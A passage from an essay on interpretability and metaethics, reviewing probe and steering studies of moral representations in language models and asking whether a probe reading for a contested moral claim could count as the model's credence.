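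*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, January 2026) covered 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five concerns, leaving out liberty. To find a direction for care, for example, the researchers used a closer comparison, between scenarios about care and scenarios about the other concerns or about breaches of social convention. They then applied the directions to Reddit posts that people had labelled by concern. In the seven models without chatbot training, each direction separated the relevant posts from the convention baseline, but the groups overlapped heavily. Their scores differed by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, even at the layer that separated them best.

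Chatbot training changed these directions differently across models. It increased the separation for care by 0.35 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B but reduced the separation for all five concerns in Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues infer that models acquire the structure from ordinary text and that later training only modifies it.

They also tested whether the directions affect what models say. Adding a concern's direction to the activation at the last token made models agree more with questionnaire items about that concern, and subtracting it made them agree less. The change in agreement was close to proportional to the amount added or subtracted for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern. This is a graded state that influences moral answers, whereas a mere topic detector need not influence them. But the questionnaire cannot show whether a model steered towards care finds the claims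 about care more plausible or gives care more weight.

### A general circuit for good and bad

A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has moral content, asks for a verdict on someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A component that affects the model's answer could be responding to any of these three features. Liga and colleagues wrote short phrases to vary one of these features at a time. Each phrase has a better and a worse version that differ by only one to three tokens.

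| Standard | Better version begins | Worse version begins | Rest of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting | Mocking | a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | Inspecting | Forgetting | the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | Greeting | Avoiding | the host when you arrive at a party |
| Evidence | Verifying | Trusting | a surprising statistic before citing it |

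Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs. The researchers kept 227: 80 moral pairs, 107 that involve prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence, and 40 descriptive pairs in which nobody's conduct is judged.

The researchers showed the phrases to 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, followed by "is morally" or just "is". A model's score for a phrase was the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable" and "right", minus that of 14 negative ones. To find out which attention heads affect the score, they ran the model on the worse version of a phrase, replaced one head's output with its output from the better version, and recorded the change in score. They then calculated each head's share by dividing the size of its effect by the total size of all heads' effects. If a model had three heads that changed the score by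 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, their shares would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

In each model, Liga and colleagues had selected ten heads using a separate set of moral pairs. If these heads were specifically moral, their combined share should be larger on the new moral pairs than on the pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence. But the ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with "morally" and 0.90 without it. Selecting heads on half of the new moral pairs and testing them on the other half did not reveal a moral circuit either.

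The models rely on these heads. When the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with their averages in the prompts containing "morally", the preference for the better version fell by a median of 23 percent for moral pairs and 28 percent for the other normative pairs. They also tested 400 scenarios from ETHICS, such as "I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people" and "I smothered the crying baby in my arms". Removing the heads reduced the score difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent for ten randomly chosen heads.

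The circuit extends beyond conduct. When the word "morally" was left out, the heads' share was as large for a pair contrasting winning and losing a raffle at a village fair as for the normative pairs. The heads seem to help the model classify things as good or bad in a broad sense, and that evaluation could be part of a preference as easily as a belief.

These results mostly concern verdicts expressed in words such as "good" and "wrong". When the researchers asked the models to choose between both versions of a phrase, labelled A and B, removing the heads had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets in only six or seven of the 14 models, so a model may choose between actions partly by other means. The researchers also gave the chatbots plain text to complete, so the results may not describe how they judge conduct in a conversation.

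Other experiments by Liga and colleagues show that models represent a moral topic and a favourable verdict along different directions. They took the average activation for the better versions of non-moral pairs and subtracted the average for the worse versions. Adding the result to an activation made all 14 models judge every kind of phrase more favourably, including moral ones. The same calculation on moral pairs gave a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94. Adding the difference between activations for moral phrases and other normative phrases made the models more likely to call something a moral matter, but lowered their evaluation of every kind of phrase.

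The models can also identify which standard applies. For example, they should complete "Comforting a crying child at the playground is a matter of" with a word such as "morality" rather than "prudence". They favoured the annotators' standard for 81 to 92 percent of such prompts. This information has a small effect on verdicts. Removing the direction for moral words, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2 to 11 percent in seven of the eight models tested. Other preferences weakened less or not at all.

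### Responding to the word "morally"

Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are vectors learned by a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder is a separate network that approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few features from the large set it has learned. Researchers often interpret a feature by looking at which texts give it a large weight. In one set of features from Llama-3.2-1B, 91 seemed moral because they separated moral prompts from neutral ones. The table gives their average weights.

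| Content of the prompt | Ends in "morally" | Ends in a neutral word |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

The supposedly moral features respond mostly to the last word of a phrase. In all 14 sets of features tested, they were at least 70 percent as active for descriptive phrases ending in "morally" as for moral phrases with the same ending. They were barely active for moral phrases ending in "is". A monitor built on them would flag "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" but miss a phrase about mocking a child if it ended in "is".

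Linear probes have a similar problem. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) describes a probe for whether a moral question is framed in terms of rules or of consequences. The probe's accuracy averaged 0.967 on three of four sources left out of its training. It fell to 0.594 on questions rewritten to avoid the wording of the training templates, where simple keyword matching scored 0.750. The probe still did better on the rewritten questions than classifiers that had learned the templates' word patterns, so it had picked up a little more than those patterns.

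### Contested claims and political personas

Even a moral probe that ignores superficial wording may detect what people approve of rather than what is good. Researchers usually train such probes on conduct that nearly everyone judges alike, so they cannot tell which of the two a probe has learned. For this reason, *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) treats the labels in ETHICS as a working reference and not as objective moral truth. Contested issues provide a better test because different groups approve of different conduct.

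In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) used American politics, but their training data contained no controversial items. For morality, they used 8,000 first-person actions in matched pairs, such as telling a supervisor truthfully that one is too sick to work and lying about it to avoid a shift. For truth, they used 9,192 statements based on Wikipedia articles: 4,596 true ones and a false version of each. They trained the probes on Llama 3.1 8B without any persona and read the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would answer.

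Each property had three kinds of probe: a logistic probe on the whole activation, one using only eight features from a sparse autoencoder, and one made from the model's representations of words such as "ethical" and "wicked". All three distinguished acceptable from unacceptable actions with about 99 percent accuracy on pairs not used in training. Their accuracy in distinguishing true from false statements was 94 to 99 percent.

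The researchers then added a one-sentence instruction to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as an American conservative Republican. The probes remained accurate on uncontroversial items, except that one truth probe's accuracy fell from 97 to 88 percent under the conservative persona. The controversial items were 300 actions on 30 topics, including abortion, gun ownership and labour unions, and 360 factual claims on 12 topics, such as climate change and election fraud. The researchers expected liberals to endorse half of these items and conservatives to endorse the other half.

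For the conservative moral positions, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3 to 21 percent under the liberal persona and 67 to 97 percent under the conservative one, depending on the probe. When the model had no persona, the probes classified nearly all the liberal positions as acceptable. Those positions scored lower under the conservative persona.

The truth probes' outputs also changed with the persona. For factual claims that liberals tend to endorse, the logistic probe gave a median probability of "true" of 86 percent without a persona and 98 percent under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, the median for these claims was well below 50 percent for all three probes. Claims that conservatives tend to endorse scored higher under the conservative persona than under the liberal one, but many still scored below 50 percent. This matches the model's written answers, which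 rarely contain climate change denial even when the prompt tells it to answer as a Republican.

Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the tests on seven other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and found broadly similar shifts. One exception was the logistic truth probe for Gemma 3 4B, which moved in the unexpected direction on conservative claims. In most models the shifts were close to zero in early layers and appeared about 40 to 50 percent of the way through the network.

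When the model was given no persona, the probes classified most of the liberal positions as true or acceptable, and the model's answers showed the same tendency. These readings could reflect the model's own opinions, but they could equally reflect what the Assistant character would endorse, since a chatbot plays that character even without instructions.

An instruction to answer as a Republican is not evidence about the ethics of gun ownership, so it should not change a credence on that question. If the probe detects what the current speaker would endorse, that would explain all of the results. The readings for ordinary conduct stay the same because liberals and conservatives agree that, for example, it is wrong to lie to a supervisor, and the readings for guns change because they disagree about guns. If this is right, 99 percent accuracy on uncontroversial conduct is little help in interpreting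 a reading on a contested question.

The effect is much larger than in the experiments where prompting a model to play a historical figure barely changed the readings for false beliefs of that figure's time. The subject matter may explain part of the difference, because a model has firmer grounds for rejecting the aether than for rejecting either party's view of labour unions. The choice of token may explain more, because an activation just before the answer probably contains information about what the model will say.

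The persona changes the model's internal representations as well as its next word. Kozlowski and colleagues took the model's representations of 9,493 common words and measured where each one lay between "liberal" and "conservative" and between "good" and "bad". Without a persona, the two positions were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" under the liberal persona (a correlation of 0.75), while words nearer "conservative" were nearer "good" under the conservative persona (0.79).

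These changes in the representations predicted changes in the model's judgements. The researchers pushed activations along one axis, such as soft to hard, while the model rated words on another, such as good to bad. The more closely a persona's representations aligned the two axes, the more the push affected the ratings. Differences between personas in this alignment had a correlation of 0.69 with differences in the effect. So while the model plays a partisan, it relates concepts to each other differently, as well as saying different things.

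### Changes in context that should matter

Some changes in context should affect a moral judgement. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages. They emphasized the good consequences of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family of the person deciding. Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

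It is debatable which of these changes should alter a credence about what is right. A vivid description of terrified screams adds little information, because the researchers kept the core outcomes fixed. Family ties could matter, since many people think we owe more to our families than to strangers. In a small survey, people responded most to family ties and least to consequences. Consequences had the largest effect on most models.

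Sauter and Schirmer also found directions in Llama-3.1-8B that control this sensitivity. For each scenario i, they subtracted the activation for the original version from that for the altered version, which gave a vector uᵢ. They then took a weighted average,

s = Σ wᵢuᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the increase in the probability of breaking the rule, or 0 if there was no increase. Subtracting a multiple of s reduced the effect of the altered context on the model's choices, and adding one increased it. The vector s does not represent a verdict or the truth of any claim. It affects how much a consideration counts, and a search for moral credences could easily mistake it for one because it changes the model's moral choices in a graded way.

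### From factual truth to moral truth

None of these probes was trained to detect truth in factual statements and then applied to moral ones. Such a probe would have an important advantage, because its training labels would not depend on anyone's moral opinions.

The closest study is *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), which trained separate probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: truths of definition, facts about the world, logical truths, truths within fiction and ethical truths. In the ethical items, taken from ETHICS, a user describes an action and the model's reply is either "This is wrong." or "This is not wrong." The probes used the activations over the reply. Each probe worked almost perfectly on its own kind of truth and transferred well to the other four, so a probe trained only on facts about the world could distinguish correct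 moral verdicts from incorrect ones.

Agreement with popular opinion would also explain this result. The factual items were basic and widely known, and the ethical items were actions that people generally judge the same way, so the true answer in both cases is the one most people would give.

Another test by Ying and colleagues suggests that the probes do not detect only literal truth. They asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expected false statements, and they counted true statements as lies. On this test, the AUROC should be near 0 for a probe that detects literal truth and near 1 for a probe that detects what the user expects. The probes trained on ordinary truths scored about 0.55.

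Ying and colleagues argue that a model has some truth directions that apply to every subject, some that apply to only one, and many in between, which makes it harder to interpret a probe's successful transfer between subjects. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing activations along most of the subject-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while pushing along the general direction slightly reduced it. A direction that works for both facts and morals may therefore help researchers read a model's representations even if the model doesn't use that direction to choose its answers.

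No published study appears to have trained a truth probe on facts alone and then applied it to contested moral propositions and their negations. The experiment is feasible with existing methods.

The researchers would begin with a large set of factual statements, half of them negated and none containing moral or evaluative words. The set should include common misconceptions labelled as false, so that a probe that tracked popular belief would do badly in training. The researchers would choose the layer using these statements alone and then freeze the probe. Kumar and colleagues have shown that this can work outside ethics. They fitted a truth direction to simple facts and negations, and without retraining it achieved an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00 on new statements in each of 15 models.

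Researchers would next check that the probe does not respond to how pleasant a statement is. "The plague killed millions of people" should score as high as "Vaccines have saved millions of people".

They would then test uncontested moral claims in groups of four, pairing a bad action and a good action each with "is wrong" and "is not wrong". The table shows the scores we would expect from three imaginary probes.

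| Sentence | Probe for truth | Probe for good conduct | Probe for "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torturing prisoners is wrong (true) | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Torturing prisoners is not wrong (false) | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Comforting a crying child is wrong (false) | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| Comforting a crying child is not wrong (true) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average for true minus average for false | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row distinguishes the truth probe from the other two. A probe for how closely an action is associated with the word "wrong" would also get 0, because the association is the same with and without "not". Many early truth probes picked up that kind of association instead of truth.

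A probe that tracks what people would agree with could still get 4. To detect this, the researchers would add moral claims on which opinion has varied between times and places, and compare the readings for "Slavery was wrong in ancient Rome" and "Most ancient Romans thought that slavery was wrong". They would also compare readings on current controversies with opinion polls. If the readings reproduced the polls, approval would explain them better than truth. Approval and truth need not share a direction, since Sturgeon and colleagues found that a probe for whether a historical persona would have believed a false claim was almost at right angles to their truth probe.

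Researchers cannot score a probe against right answers on contested claims, but they can test whether its readings are consistent. The readings for "Eating meat is wrong" and "Eating meat is not wrong" should add up to about 1. The choice of negation matters. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) uses pairs such as "They should do it" and "They should not do it", and points out that agreeing with the first commits one to rejecting the second, but rejecting the second does not commit one to agreeing with the first. Someone who thinks an action is optional would reject both, so low readings for both would not be a mistake.

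Finally, they would repeat the test under the two political personas, and after giving the model relevant new information, such as evidence that fish feel pain. If the probe measures a credence, the readings for "Eating fish is wrong" should rise after the model gets the evidence and stay the same when the persona changes.

If the probe failed on the uncontested claims, the model might have no representation of moral truth, or it might represent moral truth in a different direction from factual truth. To tell these apart, the researchers could train a second probe on half of the uncontested moral claims and test it on the other half, using the same groups of four sentences. If the second probe succeeded, the model would represent whether a verdict fits an action, but not in the way it represents whether Paris is in France.

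## What would make such a state a credence in a moral proposition

Suppose that researchers run this experiment, and the probe trained only on facts judges undisputed moral claims correctly. The researchers then try a disputed claim, "Catching fish for sport is wrong", and get a reading of 0.6. They may want to conclude that the model has a credence of 0.6 that catching fish for sport is wrong. Their reasoning, which we can call the transfer argument, runs as follows:

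- For factual sentences, the value of a certain internal state is the model's degree of confidence that the sentence is true.
- The same state is present when the model processes moral sentences.
- The model uses the state for moral sentences as it does for factual ones.
- Therefore, the value of the state for a moral sentence is the model's credence in the moral proposition.

The factual premise is already demanding, because it requires a probe's readings to behave like probabilities. Even if a probe met that standard for factual sentences, extending the claim to moral sentences would need separate evidence. A probe gives a reading for any text, even a recipe, so a reading of 0.6 for a moral sentence is no evidence that the state is present. Researchers would have to show that the probe's readings for moral sentences tend to be right, but they have no list of right answers for disputed sentences.

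### The missing answer key

Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion covers only settled claims, so it excludes disputed moral claims and others such as "most people won't benefit from taking multi-vitamins".

Future events will settle some of the other claims. One of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples is that climate change will cause a global recession by 2050. Researchers could store a model's reading for this claim today and score it in 2050. They could never score a reading for "Catching fish for sport is wrong" this way. Everyone might agree about fishing by 2050, but that would only show what people believe, and people have agreed on moral mistakes before.

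Training a probe on undisputed moral claims doesn't show whether it tracks truth or approval, because the two coincide in those cases. For factual claims, researchers can use common misconceptions to separate truth from popular belief. The moral equivalent would be a true claim that most people reject. Researchers label the claim that Roman slavery was wrong "true" because people now agree with it, so it separates truth only from past approval. To separate truth from present approval, a researcher would have to label a claim "true" when nearly everyone around her thinks it false, and she would then be training the probe on her own moral opinions.

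Some tests do not separate moral judgements from judgements about social approval. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) has models classify the behaviour in ETHICS scenarios as "socially acceptable or unacceptable" and give a confidence between 0 and 1 that it is unacceptable. A model could reasonably answer 0.95 for behaviour that most people disapprove of, even if it represented that behaviour as harmless. Its answer might express a credence, but in a proposition about society rather than about right and wrong.

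### What uniformity and coherence can add

A defender of the transfer argument can reply that researchers lack an answer key for every unsettled question, and that this doesn't stop them from inferring what a model believes. Suppose a probe works, without retraining, on claims about cities, chemistry, history and medicine. If it then gives a reading of 0.3 for the claim about multivitamins, we would reasonably take this as the model's opinion, though we don't know whether the claim is true. Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion is meant to allow this kind of inference. If the direction that worked for facts also gives coherent readings for disputed moral claims, the simplest explanation may be that the model has credences about both kinds of claim.

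This is the best case for the argument, and it is inductive, so its strength depends on how closely the new sentences resemble those already tested. A claim about vitamins is much like other medical claims, whereas a purely factual test set contains nothing like a claim that something is wrong. Success on undisputed moral claims would narrow this gap, but the result would still have to generalize to disputed ones. The probes of Kozlowski and colleagues became unreliable at that step. They classified ordinary conduct almost perfectly, but their readings on political issues changed with the persona.

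Coherence also rules out less than it seems to. Suppose that people who write about fishing fall into three equal-sized groups, each with consistent opinions.

| | Fish feel pain | If fish feel pain, catching them for sport is wrong | Catching fish for sport is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group B | Yes | No | No |
| Group C | No | Yes | No |
| Share who agree | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

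A coherence test could detect a state that marked each claim according to the majority, because the majority accepts the first two claims but rejects the third, which follows from them. But a state that tracked the share accepting each claim would pass, because 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33 satisfy the axioms of probability. A state that averaged the opinions of several characters would also pass, because any weighted average of coherent sets of credences is coherent.

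The defender can answer that the probe was trained to reject common misconceptions, so it can't simply be tracking shares of opinion. This is a good answer for factual claims, but a model might rely on consensus for moral claims because its training text contains little other evidence. The probe's readings would then follow opinion polls. They might still be credences, since many people also defer to others on moral questions, depending on whether the model treated the consensus as evidence. If it did, and it learned that most people had formed their opinion of fishing from an advertising campaign, its credence should move away from theirs, while its estimate of what they think should stay the same.

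### Thinking it wrong and being averse to it

The remaining premise is that the model uses the state for moral sentences as it does for factual ones. Suppose researchers raise the state's value for "Catching fish for sport is wrong" while the model is planning a holiday, and the model drops the fishing trip from its suggestions. The edit may have raised its credence that fishing for sport is wrong. It may instead have given the model an aversion to fishing, like that of a person who can't stand the smell. Liga and colleagues found that the attention heads that affected moral verdicts also affected judgements about prudence, etiquette and even luck in a raffle, which makes the second possibility a serious one.

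Philosophers disagree about how closely moral judgement is tied to motivation. According to *Normative Judgments Motivation and Evolution*, internalists hold that anyone who genuinely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it, while externalists hold that she might not be motivated at all. If externalists are right, a model could have a credence of 0.95 that fishing is wrong and still plan fishing trips, so a state could be a moral credence even if it had no effect on the model's conduct. If internalists are right, a state that never inclined the model against fishing could not be a judgement that fishing is wrong. An effect on conduct would not show that the state is a credence on either view, because an aversion would have the same effect.

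A state is more likely to be a credence in a moral proposition if it affects related credences as inference requires. A woman who becomes more confident that catching fish for sport is wrong should become more confident that her brother, who fishes for sport every Sunday, is acting wrongly. If she also thinks that catching fish is no worse than hunting deer, she should become more confident that hunting deer for sport is wrong. Coming to dislike fishing need not change her confidence in either claim. Researchers could test for these inferences by editing a model's state for the sentence about fishing and checking whether its answers about the brother and the deer also change.

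Researchers could also avoid the dispute about motivation by having the model act on someone else's motives. Suppose a client who loves fishing but doesn't want to do anything wrong asks the model to book a trip unless the chance that fishing is wrong exceeds 50 percent. If raising the state from 0.4 to 0.6 makes the model stop booking, and the same change has no effect when the client's limit is 80 percent, the state is working as a credence.

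The client's attitude also shows how someone can bet on a moral claim. Ridge (2018), in *Normative certitude for expressivists*, points out that people can stake something they value on whether a moral claim is true, even though a bookmaker could not take the bet because nobody could decide who had won. A person who believes that God punishes wrongdoing takes a risk whenever she tells a lie she thinks might be wrong. So does a person who wants to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. The wish has to be this general, because if she only wanted to avoid hurting animals, her choices about fishing would reveal how confident she was that it hurts them, but not how confident she was that it is wrong.

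The reasons for having a credence also differ from the reasons for having an aversion. In *Metaethical Implications*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine an evil demon who will harm your family unless you desire to keep your promises. The threat gives you an excellent reason to have the desire but no reason to think that keeping promises is right. Training can resemble this threat. If developers penalized a model whenever it helped someone plan a fishing trip, the model might acquire a strong aversion to fishing without encountering any argument that fishing is wrong.

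### Certitude, importance and robustness

In *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002), Michael Smith called evaluative judgement "Janus-faced" because it is an assessment that someone can hold with more or less confidence, and it also moves her to act. He distinguished three ways in which such a judgement can vary. Certitude is how confident she is, importance is how good or bad she takes the thing to be, and robustness is how stable her confidence is as she learns more.

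Ana and Ben are considering a fishing trip. Ana has a credence of 0.9 that catching fish for sport is wrong, but thinks that if it is wrong, its severity is only 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Ben has a credence of only 0.2, but thinks that if it is wrong, its severity is 9. Ana has read a lot about the subject, and Ben has read hardly anything. They then both read a persuasive article against fishing.

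| | Certitude | Importance | Certitude × importance | Certitude after the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.91 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Ana and Ben may be equally reluctant to go fishing, because the expected severity is the same for both. A state that tracked their reluctance would have the same value in each, although one thinks fishing is almost certainly wrong and the other thinks it probably isn't.

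Robustness is also distinct from certitude. MacAskill and colleagues describe a person who switches between strong moral opinions depending on which newspaper she has read. Her certitude is high each time, but it isn't robust. They also describe someone who starts with a very low credence that insects have moral rights. If this person studies the question and finds no reason to change their mind, their credence stays low but becomes more robust.

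A single reading for "Catching fish for sport is wrong" can capture at most one of these quantities, or some mixture of them. Which it captures depends partly on how researchers train the probe. *Value Entanglement* (2026) asks models to rate actions from −10 for the most morally wrong to 10 for the most virtuous. A probe trained to predict ratings like these would measure importance. A value near −2 would mean the model considers the action a minor wrong, not that it doubts whether the action is wrong.

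A probe that measured credence could also recover importance if researchers gave it more specific sentences. For "Catching fish for sport is slightly wrong", "Catching fish for sport is gravely wrong" and "Catching fish for sport is not wrong at all", the readings should be 0.9, 0 and 0.1 for a model with Ana's opinions, and 0, 0.2 and 0.8 for a model with Ben's. The proposition then specifies the importance, and the number measures only confidence. Measuring robustness would require a second reading after the model had received new information.

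### If moral judgements are not beliefs

So far we have assumed that a moral judgement is a kind of belief, as cognitivists hold. Non-cognitivists hold that it is a desire or something like one. Expressivists, the main group of non-cognitivists today, explain the meaning of moral sentences by the attitudes people use them to express. On a simple version of the view, someone who judges that fishing is wrong is against fishing, and there is nothing further for her to be right or wrong about.

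Smith used his three distinctions to argue against this view. A desire can vary in strength and stability. Its stability might correspond to robustness, but its strength can't be both certitude and importance, since Ana has more of one and Ben has more of the other. Cognitivists don't have this problem, because importance is part of what a person believes and certitude is how strongly she believes it.

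One response appeals to desires about desires. The strength of a woman's desire not to fish would count as importance, and the strength of her desire to have that desire would count as certitude. MacAskill and colleagues object that this assignment is arbitrary, because the two roles could equally be swapped. They also object that desires have no natural maximum. A credence of 1 is complete certainty, but it is unclear what desiring something completely would mean.

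Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, treats certitude as an ordinary degree of belief. On his account, when he wonders whether something is wrong, he is wondering how an improved version of himself, perhaps cleverer and fully informed, would feel about it. He is sure that Improved Lenman would like him to quit smoking, but has no idea whether Improved Lenman thinks it is time he got married. Certitude is his confidence about what Improved Lenman wants, and importance is how strongly Improved Lenman wants it. But a person can be certain what her improved self would want and still doubt whether it would be right. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, gives the example of Ava, who has written an essay arguing that eating meat is wrong. She can coherently think that her belief might be mistaken even if it would survive every improvement in her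 information, sensitivity and imagination.

In earlier work, Ridge made moral certainty depend partly on how strongly a person wants to do what an ideal adviser would approve of, relative to her other desires. Bykvist and Olson (2009), in *Expressivism and moral certitude*, pointed out that falling in love would then make people less certain of all their moral judgements, because their stronger desires about the person they love would make their desire to follow the adviser relatively weaker. Ridge has since given up this account.

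Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, found the extra structure in an attitude called "being for". To judge that fishing is wrong is to be for blaming people who fish. Certitude is how strongly one is for the blaming, and importance is how severe the blame would be. Ana is strongly for mild blame, while Ben is weakly for severe blame. This provides the distinction Smith asked for, but Bykvist and Olson, in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, reject the account. One problem, which MacAskill and colleagues also describe, is that depression can weaken someone's motivation to blame or praise anyone without making her less sure of what is right.

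Other non-cognitivists compare moral uncertainty to mixed feelings. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* takes up Spinoza's remark that being torn between two emotions is to the emotions what doubt is to the imagination. John Eriksson and Ragnar Francén Olinder compare part of moral uncertainty to hesitation over a vague word. Bykvist and Olson (2017) reply that this comparison runs into the same problem as earlier accounts. Ridge objects that not all ambivalence is uncertainty, using an example from Stephen Schiffer. Sally may hesitate to call Tom bald because he is a borderline case, but she doesn't think there is a fact about his hair left to discover. People who agonize over whether to reveal a friend's infidelity do think there is something to find out.

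The objection also applies to readings from a language model. A value of 0.6 might mean that the model has states both for and against fishing, or that it treats sport fishing as a borderline case of cruelty, neither of which is a credence of 0.6.

Ridge now proposes that expressivists can say what everyone else says about credences. On this view, a person's credence in a moral claim depends on how much she would risk on it, which is a fact about her whole psychology and requires no extra structure in the judgement itself. Suppose Jones thinks that a certain pleasure and a certain achievement would be equally valuable if they are valuable at all, and his credence is 0.9 that the pleasure is valuable and 0.7 that the achievement is. If he wants to do what is best, he will choose the pleasure. Ridge notes that this proposal is compatible with functionalism, and that expressivists could even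 identify the credence with whatever underlying state explains the person's bets. According to *Quasi-realism and normative certitude*, critics have found all the earlier expressivist accounts inadequate.

Even a successful account of degrees would have to explain why they should behave like probabilities. Beddor calls this the commonality challenge. We expect moral and factual credences to obey the same rules, but it is doubtful whether degrees of disapproval must do so, a problem Julia Staffel has also discussed. Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, finds that the standard arguments for probabilistic credences mostly extend to moral claims, but only if cognitivism is true. The coherence test therefore depends on a view about the nature of moral judgement. If a model's readings for "wrong" and "not wrong" added up to 1.3, a cognitivist would have reason to doubt that they were its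 credences, or to call the model irrational, while a non-cognitivist might see nothing to correct.

If moral judgements are simply desires, the conclusion of the transfer argument is false however well the probe works. A model's judgement that fishing is wrong would be a desire, and researchers would have to look for it among the model's desires. The general good-and-bad heads that Liga and colleagues found would be among the best candidates for moral judgement, though researchers would still have to distinguish how strongly the model disapproves from how sure it is. A model might also have a truth-like state for moral sentences because people write them in the same form as factual ones. On this view, that state would at most be a belief about something else, such as what people call wrong.

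The more sophisticated views are more promising. On Lenman's account, the probe could target a factual sentence about what a better-informed version of the model would want. On Ridge's account, the tests of inference and choice described above would be the right ones whether or not moral judgements represent moral facts.

### Four sources of a reading of 0.6

A reading of 0.6 for "Catching fish for sport is wrong" can arise in at least four ways, even if the probe is accurate.

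A model's credence in a moral proposition can come entirely from uncertainty about a non-moral fact. Suppose the model is certain that catching fish for sport is wrong if fish feel pain and not wrong if they don't, and has a credence of 0.6 that they do. Its credence that catching fish for sport is wrong is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

The state may track how common a moral opinion is in the training text. If 60 percent of the writers who take a position on sport fishing condemn it, such a state would have a value of 0.6. Training might well produce a state like this. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign that a small model grouped moral concerns as Moral Foundations Theory predicts, and attributed the model's arrangement to statistics of the training text. This evidence is limited because the test allowed only ten possible groupings, too few to confirm the predicted one at the usual level of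 significance.

The reading may be a mixture of personas. Suppose that one character the model can play would give the claim a credence of 0.95 and another would give it 0.08. If the first has a weight of 0.6 and the second a weight of 0.4, the result is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.602.

Neither character has a credence near 0.6. Their credences, 0.95 and 0.08, are realistic, since they lie within the ranges that Kozlowski and colleagues found for disputed conduct under opposing political personas. The mixing could happen across conversations, if researchers average the two readings, or within a single activation, if the model represents both characters as possible speakers.

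Finally, the model may divide its credence between moral theories. Suppose it is certain that fish feel pain. It has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which causing animals pain for fun is wrong, and 0.4 in a theory on which only the interests of people count. Its credence that catching fish for sport is wrong is again 0.6. The model is fundamentally uncertain about morality only in this case. Vallinder suggests that a range of probabilities may describe moral uncertainty better than a single one. A probe that gives one number could not distinguish a precise credence of 0.6 from a range from 0.4 to 0.8.

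Researchers could tell the four sources apart by changing one thing at a time. They could give the model evidence that raises its credence that fish feel pain to 0.95, or tell it to adopt each persona in turn. They could give it a philosophical argument that raises its credence in the theory that counts animal pain to 0.9. They could also train a copy on new text in which only 20 percent of writers condemn fishing and none offers a new argument. The table shows the readings we would expect if each source acted alone.

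| Source of the 0.6 | Evidence of pain | Each persona | Philosophical argument | New text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about pain | 0.95 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Divided opinion in text | 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Mixture of personas | 0.6 | 0.95 and 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Split between theories | 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The figure of 0.25 is based on the assumption that the new text reduces the first persona's weight to 0.2, since 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.08 is about 0.25. The table is also based on the assumptions that both personas already accept that fish feel pain and are unmoved by the philosophical argument, and that the model doesn't treat the opinions in the new text as evidence about what is right.

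In practice, divided opinion and personas will be the hardest to separate, because a model learns its characters from text that different groups of people wrote. Kozlowski and colleagues trained simple word-vector models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. They compared how 33 pairs of opposites, such as good and bad or soft and hard, related to one another in the two models. The differences between the liberal and conservative word-vector models had an average correlation of 0.64 with the differences between the liberal and conservative personas of eight language models. A one-sentence instruction therefore seems to produce something like the representations a model would have if it had been trained only on one side's text. A state that tracked what the current speaker's group writes would change with the persona, and the second row of the table would then look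 like the third. In either case the 0.6 would describe a population of speakers, not the model's own credence. The historical personas that Sturgeon and colleagues tested hardly changed readings for factual claims, so researchers should also run a factual control. If a persona also changes the reading for "Fish feel pain", part of its effect on the moral reading may come from its effect on the factual one.

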